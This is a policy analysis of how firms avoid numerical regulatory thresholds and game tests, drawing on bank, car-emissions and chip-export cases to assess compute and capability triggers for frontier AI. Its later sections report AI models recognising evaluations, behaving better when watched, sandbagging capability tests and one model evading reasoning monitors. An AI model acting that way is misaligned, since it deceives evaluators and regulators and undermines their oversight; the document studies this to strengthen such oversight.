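A company that knows a law's numerical threshold can stay just below it. Defenders of numerical triggers expect little of this in frontier AI. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer using less compute gets a weaker model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think a leading company couldn't hide its size. Critics expect developers to settle just below any threshold. Economists call this clustering "bunching" and have looked for it among employers, banks, carmakers and merging companies.

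### How economists measure bunching

If a duty begins at 20 employees, a large number of firms with 19 does not by itself show that firms are avoiding the duty, because small firms are more common than large ones anyway. The researcher has to estimate how many firms would have had 19 employees without the rule. One common method is to fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at each size well away from the cut-off, then extend it to the sizes near the cut-off. In this invented example, the curve predicts five fewer firms for each additional employee.

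| Employees | Firms expected | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 18 | 105 | 112 | +7 |
| 19 | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| 20 | 95 | 55 | −40 |
| 21 | 90 | 73 | −17 |
| 22 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

The table shows 57 more firms than expected just below the cut-off and 57 fewer just above it, so about 57 firms seem to have stayed small because of the rule.

The pattern also gives a rough estimate of the duty's cost. Suppose each additional employee would earn the firm €3,000 a year. Some firms that would have had 21 employees gave up two of them, and so €6,000 a year, to avoid the duty. Firms that would have had 22 were not willing to give up three employees and €9,000 a year. The duty therefore probably costs a firm of this size between €6,000 and €9,000 a year.

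The estimate depends on the curve, which nobody can observe directly. Firms may also cluster at a round number out of habit, or change only what they report. Careful researchers check whether the cluster existed before the rule and whether similar clusters appear at round numbers that trigger no duty. They also compare firms' own figures with an independent record.

### French firms with 49 employees

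Once a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council of elected staff representatives, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a spike in the number of French manufacturing firms reporting 49 employees and a shortage of firms with 50 to about 58. Firms also tended to stay at 49 employees. About 12% reported that number two years running, compared with 4% at 47. The economists estimated that the duties that begin at 50 employees were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced French output by 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

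Those estimates depend less on the spike than on a general shortage of firms above 50 employees, so they assume that, without the rule, the curve for smaller firms would have continued unchanged. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, modelled the duties mainly as a one-off cost of about a year's salary for one employee. They estimated that removing the rule would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. These economists agree that firms bunch, but their estimates of the cost to the economy differ widely.

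A later study cast doubt on whether the firms had actually stayed small. Garicano and colleagues had used the headcounts that firms reported on their tax forms. They doubted that many firms lied, because employees are hard to hide and the fines are heavy, and they also saw a jump in payroll records, though a less clear one. But when Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records using the tax form's own definition, the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

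The share of firms that understated their headcount rose from about 50% to 70% at the cut-off. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. Honest mistakes are unlikely to produce this pattern.

Firms could understate their headcount on the tax form without a tax penalty, while payroll errors could bring heavy fines. The tax-form figure was also usually the only public one, so unions and employees relied on it to decide whether a firm owed them a works council. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed when the actual headcount passed 50. Firms that understated their size later grew about as fast as the others, so many of them seem to have avoided the duties without giving up any growth.

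### American banks below $10 billion

Banks find it harder to misstate their size, because auditors and examiners check their accounts. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to a new consumer regulator, a cap on debit-card fees and annual stress tests. It added stricter rules at $50 billion.

*Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), by two staff members of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets. In the five or so years before the Dodd-Frank Act, 48% of the quarterly asset figures in that range were below $10 billion. Afterwards, 77% were. Among banks just under $10 billion, the share that crossed the line and stayed above it for a year fell from 15% to 7%. The post reports no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

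*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) also found bunching at $10 billion and $50 billion but none at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began. It estimated that the $10 billion rules cost a bank about 0.41% of its annual profits and that the $50 billion rules cost another 0.11%. The estimated total for a $50 billion bank was about $4.2 million a year, well below what banks usually reported in surveys.

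The largest bank willing to shrink to $10 billion would otherwise have had about $11 billion. It gave up 9% of its size to avoid a cost of less than half a percent of its profits, which made sense because a bank's last loans are its least profitable. To fund them, it has to pay more for deposits. In Alvero and colleagues' model, the share of profits a bank loses by shrinking is

1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

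where d is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. For $11 billion and $10 billion, d is about 0.095 and the loss is about 0.4%. Near a cut-off, then, even a cheap duty can change what firms do.

The banks changed their business as well as their accounts. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and lending more slowly.

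In 2019, regulators removed the $50 billion threshold and spread its duties over new thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), bunching below $50 billion then declined, and banks crossed that level about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion, where the rules mostly tighten existing duties. The evidence for the higher thresholds is thin because few banks are that large and only five crossed $100 billion after the change. The evidence at $50 billion is more convincing because the bunching faded after its apparent cause was removed.

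### Cars that gained weight

The U.S. Gas Guzzler Tax charges manufacturers for cars that use a lot of fuel, and the charge rises in steps. A manufacturer owes nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon but $1,000 on one rated at 22.4, which is why, as the trade magazine R&D World explains, it might re-engineer a car very slightly. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings precisely enough to qualify for better treatment under the tax and on mandatory fuel-economy labels. These changes improved fuel economy, but often only enough to reach the next step.

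Japan's fuel-economy standard had a worse side effect, because making a car heavier could help manufacturers meet it. The target fell in steps as weight increased. Suppose cars up to 1,500 kilograms must travel 15 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and heavier cars only 13. A car that weighs 1,490 kilograms and travels 14 kilometres on a litre fails the standard, but it passes if the manufacturer adds 11 kilograms.

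Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that Japanese cars became heavier in response to the rule. Their data covered ten years and two changes in the regulations, according to E2e, an energy-efficiency research group. In an early draft, Ito and Sallee found that 10% of vehicles bunched at the weight steps. They estimated the harm at about $1,500 for each car that gained weight, or $700 million a year, because heavier cars are more dangerous to other people on the road. The rule was meant to save fuel, but it gave manufacturers a reason to add weight, which tends to increase fuel use.

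### Mergers and chemicals below the reporting line

American companies must report planned mergers to the competition authorities if the deal is large enough. The minimum rose from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied the deals that no longer had to be reported. Investigations of them fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributed practically all of the rise to companies taking advantage of the reduced scrutiny.

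This shows that a cut-off can change conduct well below the line, because companies know that regulators have stopped looking there. It isn't bunching in the strict sense, since companies could benefit without changing a deal's size. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that more mergers don't necessarily mean less competition. In the dialysis industry, however, exempt mergers concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care, according to a later study described in Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. Requiring reports of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

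Some companies also adjust their deals to stay below reporting thresholds. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) notes that the vast majority of American deals now go through without antitrust review. The underlying study, by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, found roughly 40% more deals than expected just below the reporting threshold. Those deals tended to include terms that gave the parties more room to agree on a low official price.

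The evidence on chemicals is weaker. American factories must report releases of certain PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, if they handle more than 100 pounds of one in a year. The environmental group EWG (2022) explained that a factory could exceed that amount and still avoid reporting by keeping each PFAS below 1% of a mixture, but it did not measure how many factories did so. The Environmental Protection Agency removed this exemption for PFAS in 2023.

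Reducing the amount of a chemical can be what a regulator wants. The process-safety rule for chemical plants applies to sites with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine. A waterworks can avoid the rule by disinfecting with bleach, which removes the danger of a gas cloud. It can also keep less chlorine on site and order more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the roads. *Preventing Toxic Terrorism*, a 2006 survey by the Center for American Progress, identified 284 facilities that had switched to safer chemicals or processes or moved to safer places. It didn't measure how many others had only reduced their stocks.

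Cut-offs can also distort the statistics that regulators use to judge a rule. Lori Bennear, whose study of planning laws found a 30% reduction in toxic releases, estimated in 2008 that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might come from plants falling below the reporting threshold. Those plants could still be releasing chemicals that they no longer had to report.

### Chips built to fit the export rules

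The clearest example from the AI industry involves hardware. In October 2022, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles.

Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed an export licence. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia did the same in its next generation with the H800, which scored more than three times the processing limit but was legal to export because its connections were slow enough. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048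 H800s.

The Commerce Department dropped the limit on connection speed in October 2023 and added new limits on processing. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began. The H20 was useful for running finished models because its memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time of the first rule. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

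Nvidia broke no rule, and the limits did make its chips less useful for training. Slower connections make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, and the H20 was much worse than the H100 for this work. But Nvidia could comply with the first rule by weakening only one feature, which let it keep the most valuable part of its product. It could make that change quickly, and it had reason to, because the Chinese market was worth billions of dollars a year.

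### What made avoidance cheap

**The value of what the rule counts** explains much of the difference between these cases. A bank that stays below $10 billion gives up loans, so only banks close to the line find it worthwhile. A Japanese carmaker could add a few kilograms cheaply, and a French firm could leave an employee off a tax form at no cost. Training compute is more like bank assets than vehicle weight, if the developer reports it accurately.

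A developer planning to use slightly more compute than the threshold would still give up very little by staying below it. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, a model's error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.05. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations and stopped just below 10^26 would increase its model's error by only about half a percent. Stopping there instead of at 10^27 would raise the error by about 12%, far too much for a company competing to have the best model. Compute thresholds should therefore cause some bunching among developers whose plans are just over the line, but very little among the leaders.

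Bunching of this kind does limited damage because the regulator loses only a few models slightly weaker than the least capable ones it covers, much as if the law had set the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26. Developers would do more damage if they stayed below the threshold on paper but kept all of the model's ability, as the French firms kept their employees.

**The size of the duty at a cut-off** determines how far a firm will go to avoid it. Under Alvero and colleagues' formula, a bank would shrink by up to 9% to avoid a duty that costs 0.4% of profits. If the duty cost 10% of profits, a bank that would otherwise have had $17 billion in assets would shrink to $10 billion. AI developers have different finances, but the same reasoning suggests that a licence that could delay a release for months would cause much more bunching than a duty to publish a document. The Cleveland Fed's results suggest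 that regulators can reduce the incentive to stay below a cut-off by introducing duties in stages, although each new stage creates a smaller incentive.

Firms can more easily avoid a threshold by splitting up an activity when the law counts each part separately. The PFAS exemption depended on each chemical's share of a mixture, so a factory could use several PFAS and report none. Dodd-Frank counts all of a banking group's assets together, so a bank gains nothing by dividing them among subsidiaries. In France, a business could split a firm of 50 employees into two firms of 25, but it would have to keep separate accounts and run the two independently. Garicano and colleagues also found the spike among firms with no affiliates, so splitting can't be the main explanation there. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also counts affiliated companies together, but a compute threshold for individual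 models is easier to avoid, because a company can divide its computing among several models without splitting into separate firms.

### Looking for bunching among AI developers

None of these studies measured AI developers' training runs, so they can't show whether any developer has kept a model just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Leading companies have crossed both thresholds, although xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 before any American state law used that figure. But bunching would be most likely among smaller developers close behind, and the leaders' behavior is weak evidence of what they do.

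Even a real pile-up would be hard to detect. The French economists studied about 200,000 manufacturing firms, while only a few dozen AI models come near these thresholds. Suppose ten models fell within a factor of two of 10^26 and eight were below it. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, at least eight would fall below the line by chance about one time in 18.

Public estimates of training compute are also imprecise. The two standard methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations could easily be estimated at anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. If ten developers had stopped at exactly that level, outside estimates would place some above the EU threshold and some below it. Garicano and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation, where enough measurement error made the spike at 49 employees almost impossible to see.

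Developers could supply better figures, but a regulator would need to check them to avoid the mistake made in France. The European Commission's 30% margin for error is a reasonable allowance for honest uncertainty, but it also means that reports clustered just below 10^25 could come from developers limiting their training compute, choosing low estimates of it, or both. Comparing a sample of reports with cloud companies' records would help to distinguish these explanations, as payroll records did in France.

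A developer may also stop just below a threshold because it ran out of money or chips, or found that further training wasn't worth the cost. The best evidence of avoidance would be a change in plans, such as a company cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.8 × 10^25 soon after a law passed. Researchers could also use the gap between the European and American thresholds. If developers that sell in Europe began to cluster below 10^25 after the EU's rules took effect in August 2025, and developers that don't sell there showed no such pattern, the rules would be the most likely reason.

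## Whether tests keep measuring real performance

A company that wants to escape a rule without shrinking or weakening its product may try to influence the measurement. Capability triggers are particularly vulnerable to this because a test result decides which duties apply. Like any performance standard, they work only while the test reflects what the product does in use. Car regulators have decades of evidence on what happens to a test once large sums depend on it.

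### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

European authorities base a new car's official carbon dioxide emissions on a laboratory test, in which the car drives on rollers. In 2009, the EU set binding targets for each manufacturer's average emissions, with penalties for exceeding them. The official average had been falling by about 1% a year, then began to fall by about 3% a year. Manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early.

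Drivers saw much less improvement. Since 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, has compared official figures with fuel records from the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined data on about 1.3 million cars from drivers, company fleets and magazine tests. Cars from 2001 emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and cars from 2017 39% more. According to the ICCT's *Real-world fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of new passenger cars in Europe* (2016), the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015.

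Most of the official reduction therefore did not occur in real driving. The official average fell 29%, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015. The ICCT estimated in 2016 that real emissions were 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2015. If so, real emissions fell only 8%, from about 185 grams to 170.

Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growing gap to manufacturers optimising cars for the test and using loopholes in its rules. For example, manufacturers supplied the figures for the road resistance that the rollers had to imitate, and independent laboratories measured higher values. The test also ran with the air conditioning off. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which is when its engineers could best adapt the car to the test. The gap stopped growing after 2015, possibly because manufacturers had met one target and the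 next was five years away.

The EU began replacing the test in 2017 with one that more closely resembles ordinary driving. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) found that the gap for cars registered in 2018 was 30% under the old test and 8% under the new one. The gap then began to widen again. The table gives figures from several ICCT studies, including one for 2014 from the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*. The figures for the new test exclude plug-in hybrids.

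| Year of car | Laboratory test | Road emissions above official figure | Road data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 8% | Several countries |
| 2010 | Old | 21% | German drivers |
| 2011 | Old | 24% | German drivers |
| 2014 | Old | 38% | Several countries |
| 2015 | Old | 42% | Several countries |
| 2016 | Old | 40% | Several countries |
| 2017 | Old | 39% | Several countries |
| 2018 | Old | 30% | German drivers |
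| 2018 | New | 8% | German drivers |
| 2021 | New | 18% | Meters in cars |
| 2022 | New | 18% | Meters in cars |
| 2023 | New | 19% | Meters in cars |
| 2023 | New | 12% | German drivers |

The German drivers mostly own their cars, while the meters also cover company cars, which tend to use more fuel than their official figures. The jump from 8% in 2018 to 18% in 2021 therefore comes largely from the change in data source. The German records alone show a slower rise, from 8% to 12% in five years.

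Plug-in hybrids did far worse because their emissions depend on how often the owner charges the battery, and the official calculation assumes much more electric driving than owners do. Real emissions were 265% above the official figure for those registered in 2021 and 401% above it for those registered in 2023. The EU changed the formula in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026). An accurate laboratory measurement of an engine can still produce a misleading figure if the calculation makes wrong assumptions about how people will use the car.

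### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen went further than exploiting loopholes by installing software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2016.

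The official emissions test could not expose software that Volkswagen had designed to pass it. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, raised concerns in 2014 after measuring high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would screen cars for such software. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, along with $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

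High emissions were common across the industry. The ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* reviewed tests of diesels that regulators had approved before on-road testing began. It found "suspicious" levels in at least 77% of the tests and vehicle averages. TU Dresden (2025) reports that emissions from new diesels rose for a long time even as legal limits tightened.

### What on-road testing changed

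Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. The European Commission had been studying this method since 2007, well before the scandal. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports road tests of 117 cars. Most of the older diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides than their laboratory limits of 0.18 grams per kilometre or less, and some exceeded those limits by several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the on-road rules met the on-road limits.

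Those limits were generous at first, because portable equipment is less precise than a laboratory. A diesel could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. The EU later cut the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.1, or 88 milligrams. Regulators could therefore start with an imperfect test and tighten the allowance as the equipment improved.

Independent measurements also show a large improvement. Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025), in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, followed vehicles on Slovenian roads and sampled their exhaust. Diesels approved with the on-road test emitted 86% less nitrogen oxide than a recent generation approved without it. But a few very dirty vehicles accounted for a growing share of total emissions. Tests of new models can't detect when an owner later disables the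 pollution controls.

The record on carbon dioxide is much weaker. The EU improved the laboratory test for it but set no binding limit for emissions on the road. Official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%, or by only 1% excluding zero-emission cars. The comparison with nitrogen oxides isn't perfect, because exhaust treatment can remove them but can't do much about fuel consumption. Still, it suggests that testing a product in use works better than making the laboratory test more realistic.

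Deliberate cheating is also hard to prove. In *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), about 1.6 million claimants accused several manufacturers of using illegal devices in diesels. The High Court in London held that an illegal device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it. Weaker controls outside the test were not enough to make a device illegal, and both sides accepted that these older cars didn't have to meet the test's limits on the road. Under this definition, a car can pollute heavily on the road without breaking the rule against cheating. The claimants' law firm, Leigh Day (2026), says the judge found illegal devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles.

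### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand's building rules failed for a different reason. Officials often had no good way to measure what the law required. The country's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed instructions with goals, such as protecting people's health and safety. A builder could use a new material or method if an official or a private certifier judged that the building would meet the goals. The government hoped this would encourage cheaper and better construction.

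Mediterranean-style houses became fashionable in the mid-1990s. Many had no eaves to keep rain off the walls, and their continuous outer layer of plaster or fibre cement had no gap behind it for water to drain. From 1995, builders often used untreated timber for the frames. Wind drove rain through cracks in the outer layer, and the trapped water rotted the timber.

May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, reports that local authorities and private certifiers could not judge how the new wall systems would perform. The law set no performance objective for shelter and did not detail how a building should keep out moisture. Developers could build where officials were lenient and choose between the local authority and a private certifier. May describes the result as a race to the bottom in approval standards.

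Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* cites an estimate that 42,000 homes leaked (range 22,000 to 89,000) and that repairs and related costs would total NZ$11.3 billion. Layton warns against treating this as the net cost of the new law, because some houses would have leaked under the old rules and cheaper building methods also had benefits. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) also questions whether performance-based regulation caused the failure. The official inquiries blamed weak certification and oversight but still supported setting goals for buildings. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the replacement system introduced in 2004 was more conservative but still performance-based.

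Given these objections, the case is a poor argument against performance standards in general, but a better one against adopting a standard before anyone can verify the results. A frontier AI law that required models to be "safe against misuse" without naming a test would put assessors in a similar position to the New Zealand certifiers. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also notes that local authorities had poor ways of passing on information about how the rules were working. Rot can take years to become visible, so builders could repeat a bad design thousands of times before the first houses failed.

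### A chemicals law that made tests hard to order

A regulator can also have good tests but little power to order them. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA often needed test results to justify ordering tests. Before it could require a company to test a chemical, it had to show that existing data were inadequate. It also had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large amounts and either many people could be exposed to it or much of it could enter the environment.

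Each requirement also needed a formal regulation, which the EPA said could take two to ten years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the results in 2005 in *Chemical Regulation*. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the agency had since required tests on fewer than 200 of them, or about 0.3%. Only about 15% of companies' notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data.

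Companies had little reason to fill the gap themselves, because if they looked for risks and found a substantial one, they had to report it. A voluntary programme that the EPA launched in 1998 did produce some information. Companies agreed to provide data on more than 2,200 chemicals that they made in large quantities, but they had to supply only a basic set and could use existing studies instead of new tests.

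In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to let the EPA order tests without writing a regulation. The agency also no longer has to show a possible risk first when it needs the data to assess a chemical. In January 2021, it issued orders covering nine chemicals. Regulators using a capability trigger for AI need a similar power from the start. If they could require tests only of models that already seemed dangerous, they would mostly test models whose developers had published worrying results.

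### How well AI tests have held up

AI models often recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from ordinary use. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People did better, at about 92%.

Such suspicions appear often in newer models' outputs. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, also found more signs that the model recognized when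 it was being evaluated.

Tests overstate how well a model behaves if it can tell them from ordinary use and behaves better in them. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos did this, because it might be equally suspicious in ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research both found that models misbehaved somewhat more when they were less aware of being tested. Some good test results therefore probably overstate how well models behave in ordinary use.

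This evidence concerns behaviour more than ability, and a capability trigger depends on ability. A model that refuses to attack a network during a test may still solve hacking exercises when evaluators ask it to. To avoid setting off a capability trigger, it would have to score lower than it could. Researchers have seen models do this, but mostly in artificial situations that gave the model a reason to score badly. For now, evaluation awareness is a greater threat to tests of whether a model will deceive its developer than to tests of whether it can write an exploit. Regulators can't count on that lasting, because a model that recognises a test has one of the abilities it would need to hide its skills.

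**Scores depend on effort.** *Why benchmarking is hard* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported that changing only the software around a model altered GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11%, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15%. A tester could honestly report either result. As with plug-in hybrids, the score may be accurate for the test conditions but not reflect how people will use the product.

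**Benchmarks become less informative as models improve.** When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026, models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A test on which every leading model scores above 90% can still show that they have passed a lower threshold, but it is of little use for identifying the most capable model or measuring how far they have moved beyond that threshold.

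A benchmark can also stop measuring the intended skill before models reach full marks. In February 2026, OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores without making them better programmers. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. A legal threshold based on this benchmark could have covered some models by mistake and missed others.

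### Cheating by the maker and by the product

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that changed how its cars behaved during tests. An AI developer could similarly train a model to fail a dangerous-capability test, or choose weak test conditions. But a model may also learn during training to recognise evaluations and act differently in them, without anyone intending it. A rule like the High Court's, which depends on the purpose of a device, would be poorly suited to that kind of failure. An AI law would do better to require developers to investigate and report any large difference between behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the cause. It could reserve the heaviest penalties for deliberate deception.

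A carmaker wants low emissions figures for both regulators and customers, but an AI developer may want a low score on a test that triggers legal duties and a high score in its advertising. Regulators can therefore check the scores a company reports against the ones it advertises. If a company advertises that its model solves 80% of a set of security tasks but reports 50% on similar ones to the government, officials can ask it to explain the difference. This check won't help much with biological weapons, since few companies would advertise that their model can help make them.

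Test results may also be harder to reproduce for AI than for car emissions. Two engineers who measure the same car's exhaust under the same driving conditions should get similar results, even if the car contains illegal software. A language model can respond differently to small changes in wording, and nobody can list all the cues it might use to detect a test.

### Keeping the tests honest

Undisclosed tests, like those in the American pre-release review, should keep measuring real performance for longer, especially if the regulator replaces the tasks regularly. But if evaluators send the tasks to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see them, so the contract or the law has to restrict how it uses the records. A model can also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the tasks. More realistic tasks may reduce this problem, but better models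 will probably notice smaller clues.

**Monitoring after release** is the nearest equivalent to testing cars on the road. New cars in the EU must now carry devices that record their fuel consumption, according to the European Commission. Díaz and colleagues used data from about 8 million cars, far more than any laboratory could test. But manufacturers collected much of this data only when cars were serviced or repaired, so it covered only 13% of the ordinary combustion and hybrid cars registered in 2023. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can collect evidence much faster, including from its own employees' use before release.

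Monitoring works best for problems that are common enough to observe, such as an agent cheating on programming tasks. It is much less useful for a capability that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone uses it, or for private copies of an open-weight model. OpenAI's system card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so regulators shouldn't assume a monitor will stay accurate as models improve.

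**Embedded assessors** work inside the company, where they may be able to see more than final scores. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. With enough access, assessors could check whether a developer tested the same version it released, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether it ignored a worse result from an earlier run.

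These arrangements address some of the weaknesses that let Volkswagen's software go unnoticed for years, but the companies chose the assessors and agreed the scope of their work. OpenAI can also request delays in publication. European carmakers, by contrast, can't sell a new model until it passes the on-road test. A capability trigger would need comparable legal backing, including a right for assessors to repeat a test under conditions the developer didn't choose.

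## Whether thresholds can be revised as fast as technology moves

A trigger that nobody games can still go out of date if its threshold stays fixed while the technology improves. Lawyers call this ossification. The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limit on computer exports, which was based on how many operations a machine could perform per second. Officials raised the limit often, but they kept using operations per second for about ten years after experts first called it a poor measure.

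### Computer exports from 1992 to 2006

The United States wanted to keep China, Russia and some other countries from using American computers to develop nuclear and other weapons. From August 1991, the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a peak speed calculated from the machine's design. Exporters needed a licence for a computer rated above the limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) traced the increases in that limit for Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

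| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Foreign buyers generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Foreign buyers generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
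| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

Between 1996 and 2002, the US export limit on computer performance for civilian buyers in China and Russia rose 27-fold, to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The president could change the limit without a new law, and each change followed the market closely. In August 2000, officials set it at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The 2002 limit reportedly matched a popular 32-processor server.

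Officials had a reasonable argument for this approach, since a licence requirement achieves little once foreign companies sell equivalent machines. But wider availability doesn't make a computer less useful to a weapons designer. Congress had required the president to assess every military use of computers up to each new limit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the August 2000 justification covered only 22 of 172 known uses and did not assess how any of them would affect national security.

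Congress also slowed part of the process. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The president could raise that threshold, but the increase took effect only six months after a written report to Congress. An increase to 12,500 took effect on 14 August 2000. Sixteen days later, President Clinton announced another, to 28,000, which could not take effect until February 2001. Manufacturers expected to be selling a four-processor machine rated at about 24,000, almost twice the threshold in force, by autumn 2000.

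### Replacing the measure

Raising the limit did not fix a worse problem, which was that MTOPS no longer reflected the computing power a buyer could get. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) explained that the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the machine could fetch data from memory. Buyers could also link small computers into clusters. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, although no single machine in them needed a licence.

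A Stanford study commissioned by the government called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995. By 2001, GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington think tank wanted to abandon it. Clinton agreed in January 2001 that the controls lacked a meaningful standard, but kept them because the 1997 law required them. In 2003, the House rejected a repeal of that law's computer provisions by 217 votes to 207. Some defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect benchmark everyone understood was better than none.

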